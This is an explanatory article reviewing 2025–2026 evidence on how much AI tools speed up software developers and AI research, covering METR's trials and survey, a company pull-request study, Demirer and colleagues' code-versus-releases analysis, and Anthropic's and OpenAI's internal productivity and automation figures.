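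Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial of this kind that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real issues from large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is

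change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Over 246 issues, using AI increased the time developers took by 19%. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The forecasts also helped correct for a chance imbalance in the coin flips. The issues on which developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder, and the raw averages differed by 34%. The developers had estimated each issue's difficulty before the flip, so Becker and colleagues could adjust for the imbalance, which reduced the difference to 19%.

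Fixing the tasks in advance was also important because developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work on issues where AI was available. Counting lines would have shown a large productivity gain, even though the tools slowed developers down.

Screen recordings show that developers working with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They knew their projects extremely well, so the AI could add little to their knowledge, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, which made mistakes easy. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Earlier trials had found that AI made developers 21% and 56% faster, but those trials used artificial tasks such as writing a very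 basic web server.

The tools in this trial are now obsolete, so the 19% is mainly of historical interest. The gap between what developers believed and the measured times is more relevant today, because so much other evidence depends on people's own estimates. The developers predicted reasonably well which issues would take a long time, but they misjudged how much AI would help.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

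METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

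The returning developers appear to have gone from slower to faster with AI, although both of the newer intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

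An example shows how this biases the result. A developer has ten tasks, each of which takes four hours by hand. With AI, six of them take 3.6 hours each and the other four take one hour each.

- All ten tasks take 40 hours by hand and 25.6 hours with AI, which is 36% less.
- The first six take 24 hours by hand and 21.6 hours with AI, which is 10% less.

If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the trial will show a saving of about 10%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it balances only the tasks that enter the trial. Recruiting more developers who behave this way would produce a narrower interval around the wrong number. The same bias arises when the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

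Some participants also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people mostly gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI is too short, which again makes AI look less useful than it is.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. This assumes that AI saves the most time on the tasks that developers hold back. Developers could be misjudging those tasks, as developers in the first trial misjudged AI's average effect. Still, AI probably saves some time on a task that a developer expects to finish ten times faster with it. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

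METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem. Part of the difference between the trials may come from who was willing to work for less.

Agents also make it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose a developer starts an agent on one task, works on another for 50 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes checking the agent's work. The first task took either an hour or 10 minutes, depending on whether the 50 minutes count.

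Other designs have different weaknesses. A trial could assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout, so developers would have no reason to hold back particular tasks. But even more developers might refuse to join, and the result would be less precise for the same number of people. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. METR's *Notes* list a study in which nobody had to give up AI. Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to look for an upper limit on their gains from AI.

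### What workers say about themselves

A survey also doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it relies on people's judgment of their own productivity. METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

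Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. In an example from METR, a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a website that would take 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helps with nothing else, doing the same work by hand would take

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks

The researcher can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But the researcher would not have built the website without AI, and the website may add very little to the value of the week's work.

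The value figures are also doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. Two questions that should have produced roughly equivalent answers did not. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may be better judges of their productivity, they may have overcorrected, or their work may be different.

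METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It found public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims about agents that seemed implausible. One appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though probably not worth ten times as much. The last two had given too little information to judge.

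Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's first trial measured a slowdown in the spring of 2025, though among different people. The increase from 1.3 to 2 is more trustworthy than either number if people overestimate by about the same factor each year, but nobody has checked whether they do.

Another way to test such claims is to ask what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month, which suggests that they find the tools very useful. But the answers varied enormously, and nobody had to pay. An employee's productivity also mainly benefits the employer, so a worker could rationally offer much less than the tools are worth.

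### A company that wanted twice as many pull requests

Company records show what people produced without relying on anyone's memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied its records on condition of anonymity and took no part in the analysis. Outsiders can read the analysis code but not the data.

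By April 2026, each active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025. Other things had also changed at the company, so to isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in a developer's output after the developer started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If the developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 15 while the coworkers go from 10 to 12, the estimate is that AI multiplied the developer's output by 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

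The main estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its previous level by April 2026. Developers gained about 12% when they first used AI, and the rest came gradually as they used it more. A short study would therefore have found only a small effect.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. More productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster, which may account for some of the apparent gain from practice. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who have not yet started, estimated average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The ordinary method estimated the same average at 42%. He and colleagues argue that the stricter methods understate an effect that grows over time.

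The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But longer pull requests aren't necessarily more valuable. Bug fixes increased more than new features, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones made by AI.

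The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down on mature projects they knew well. The company also had conditions that favour AI, including no limits on developers' use of it. Its average monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

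Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a review with written comments fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

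The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but only weak evidence about slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. METR's study of SWE-bench patches also suggests that automated checks miss things people care about, because maintainers would have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests.

### Why faster coding means less than faster delivery

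Suppose a new feature takes ten days from request to release. Coding takes four of them, and the other six go to planning, review, testing and release. AI then makes the coding five times faster:

new time = 6 + 4/5 = 6.8 days

speed-up = 10 / 6.8 ≈ 1.5

In general, if coding is a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time, the feature would still need six days, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.7. The speed-up is smaller still if the extra code slows another stage. If review originally took two of the six days and now takes four, the feature needs 8.8 days and the speed-up is only 1.14.

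Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how the gains from AI tools shrink between writing code and releasing software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Their data combine public GitHub activity for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used which tools. They compared each new AI user with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The table shows the effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

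| Output per developer | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The same developers with the same tools would show a gain of 180% in a study of commits and 30% in a study of releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly code can substitute for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. To see what 0.25 implies, take a single stage in which code and human effort start with equal weight and human effort stays the same. If *c* is the amount of code compared with before, then

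output = (½ × c⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

Twice as much code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

The study also tracked four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and either explanation fits the data. The study leaves out software that companies write for business customers or for internal use, which is a large part of what programmers do. As at He and colleagues' company, developers chose whether to adopt AI, so the estimates depend on how well the comparison developers match the adopters.

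### What Anthropic counts

AI companies can study their own staff in more detail than anyone else can, but outsiders mostly can't check the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counted lines, using its own system to identify the ones Claude wrote, and thinks the true share is higher because the system misses some. Like Boris Cherny's count of his own pull requests, this share doesn't measure how much people had to specify and correct, so we can't tell from it how much time they saved.

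Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI had increased their output about fourfold, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tries to work out what eight times as much code implies about total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

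uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so it would allow at most a doubling here. But under that assumption, researchers could not have produced eight times as much useful code, because after doubling their code they would have run out of other work to combine it with. So they must be using code to replace some of their other work, or much of the new code is worth little.

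Kwa mostly assumes the first. He rejects elasticities below about 0.5, because AI would then have to make coding more than 23 times faster to explain the eightfold increase. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25. Their estimate comes from public software projects and may not apply to AI research, but if it did, much of Anthropic's extra code would probably be padding or work of little value.

Kwa calculates that developers in METR's first trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long, a version of his model that assumes AI helps less with important code gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His best guess is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its staff divide their time and how useful the new code is.

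### Has research become twice as fast?

Anthropic itself is more cautious about how much AI has increased its overall pace. Kwa quotes its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but still not twice as fast.

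This is compatible with researchers being more than twice as productive, because progress in AI also depends on computing. One rough estimate that Kwa cites is

pace of progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If the amount of computing stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 for researchers makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles the pace. Kwa could not assess Anthropic's conclusion because the company has not published its method. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion because it uses a doubling of the pace as a threshold.

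Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

This test measures what an agent can do alone on a task with a clear score, so it doesn't measure uplift. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't apply to real training. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the inefficiency, Opus 4.8 improved the record by only about 1.5%. The comparison between models is more informative than the speed-up figure of 52, because all the models start from the same code. Anthropic designed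 and ran the test, but another group could repeat it with the code and the checks.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice 64% of the time, and Opus 4.5's 51% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Because the first set included only moments when the person had chosen badly, the improvement between models is better evidence than the 64%, though it still depends on Claude being a fair judge of Claude.

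### Who led the work, and who stepped in

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its work on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work reached AL5. Anthropic says in its announcement that it used its own models to make the ratings.

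A count of work above a fixed level can rise quickly even when the work changes only modestly. More than 90% of Anthropic's work is now at AL3 or above. If much of it was just below AL4 in February, a small improvement could have moved a quarter of it to AL4. The 26% figure also doesn't show how much time anyone saved, or whether people would have done the same work without AI.

OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration*. It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

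If an agent succeeds at 70 of 100 tasks but needs a person's help with 40 of those, it completes only 30 alone. The amount of help also matters, since an intervention could be a one-line clarification or an afternoon of debugging. To calculate how much time the agent saves, OpenAI would have to report how long people spent on these interventions and how long they would have needed to do the tasks without the agent.

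Outsiders may soon be able to check some of Anthropic's figures. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company believes other laboratories could produce the same index and that third parties could validate the results. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that these evaluators will have access to internal systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's employees. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that their work will include monitoring key metrics.
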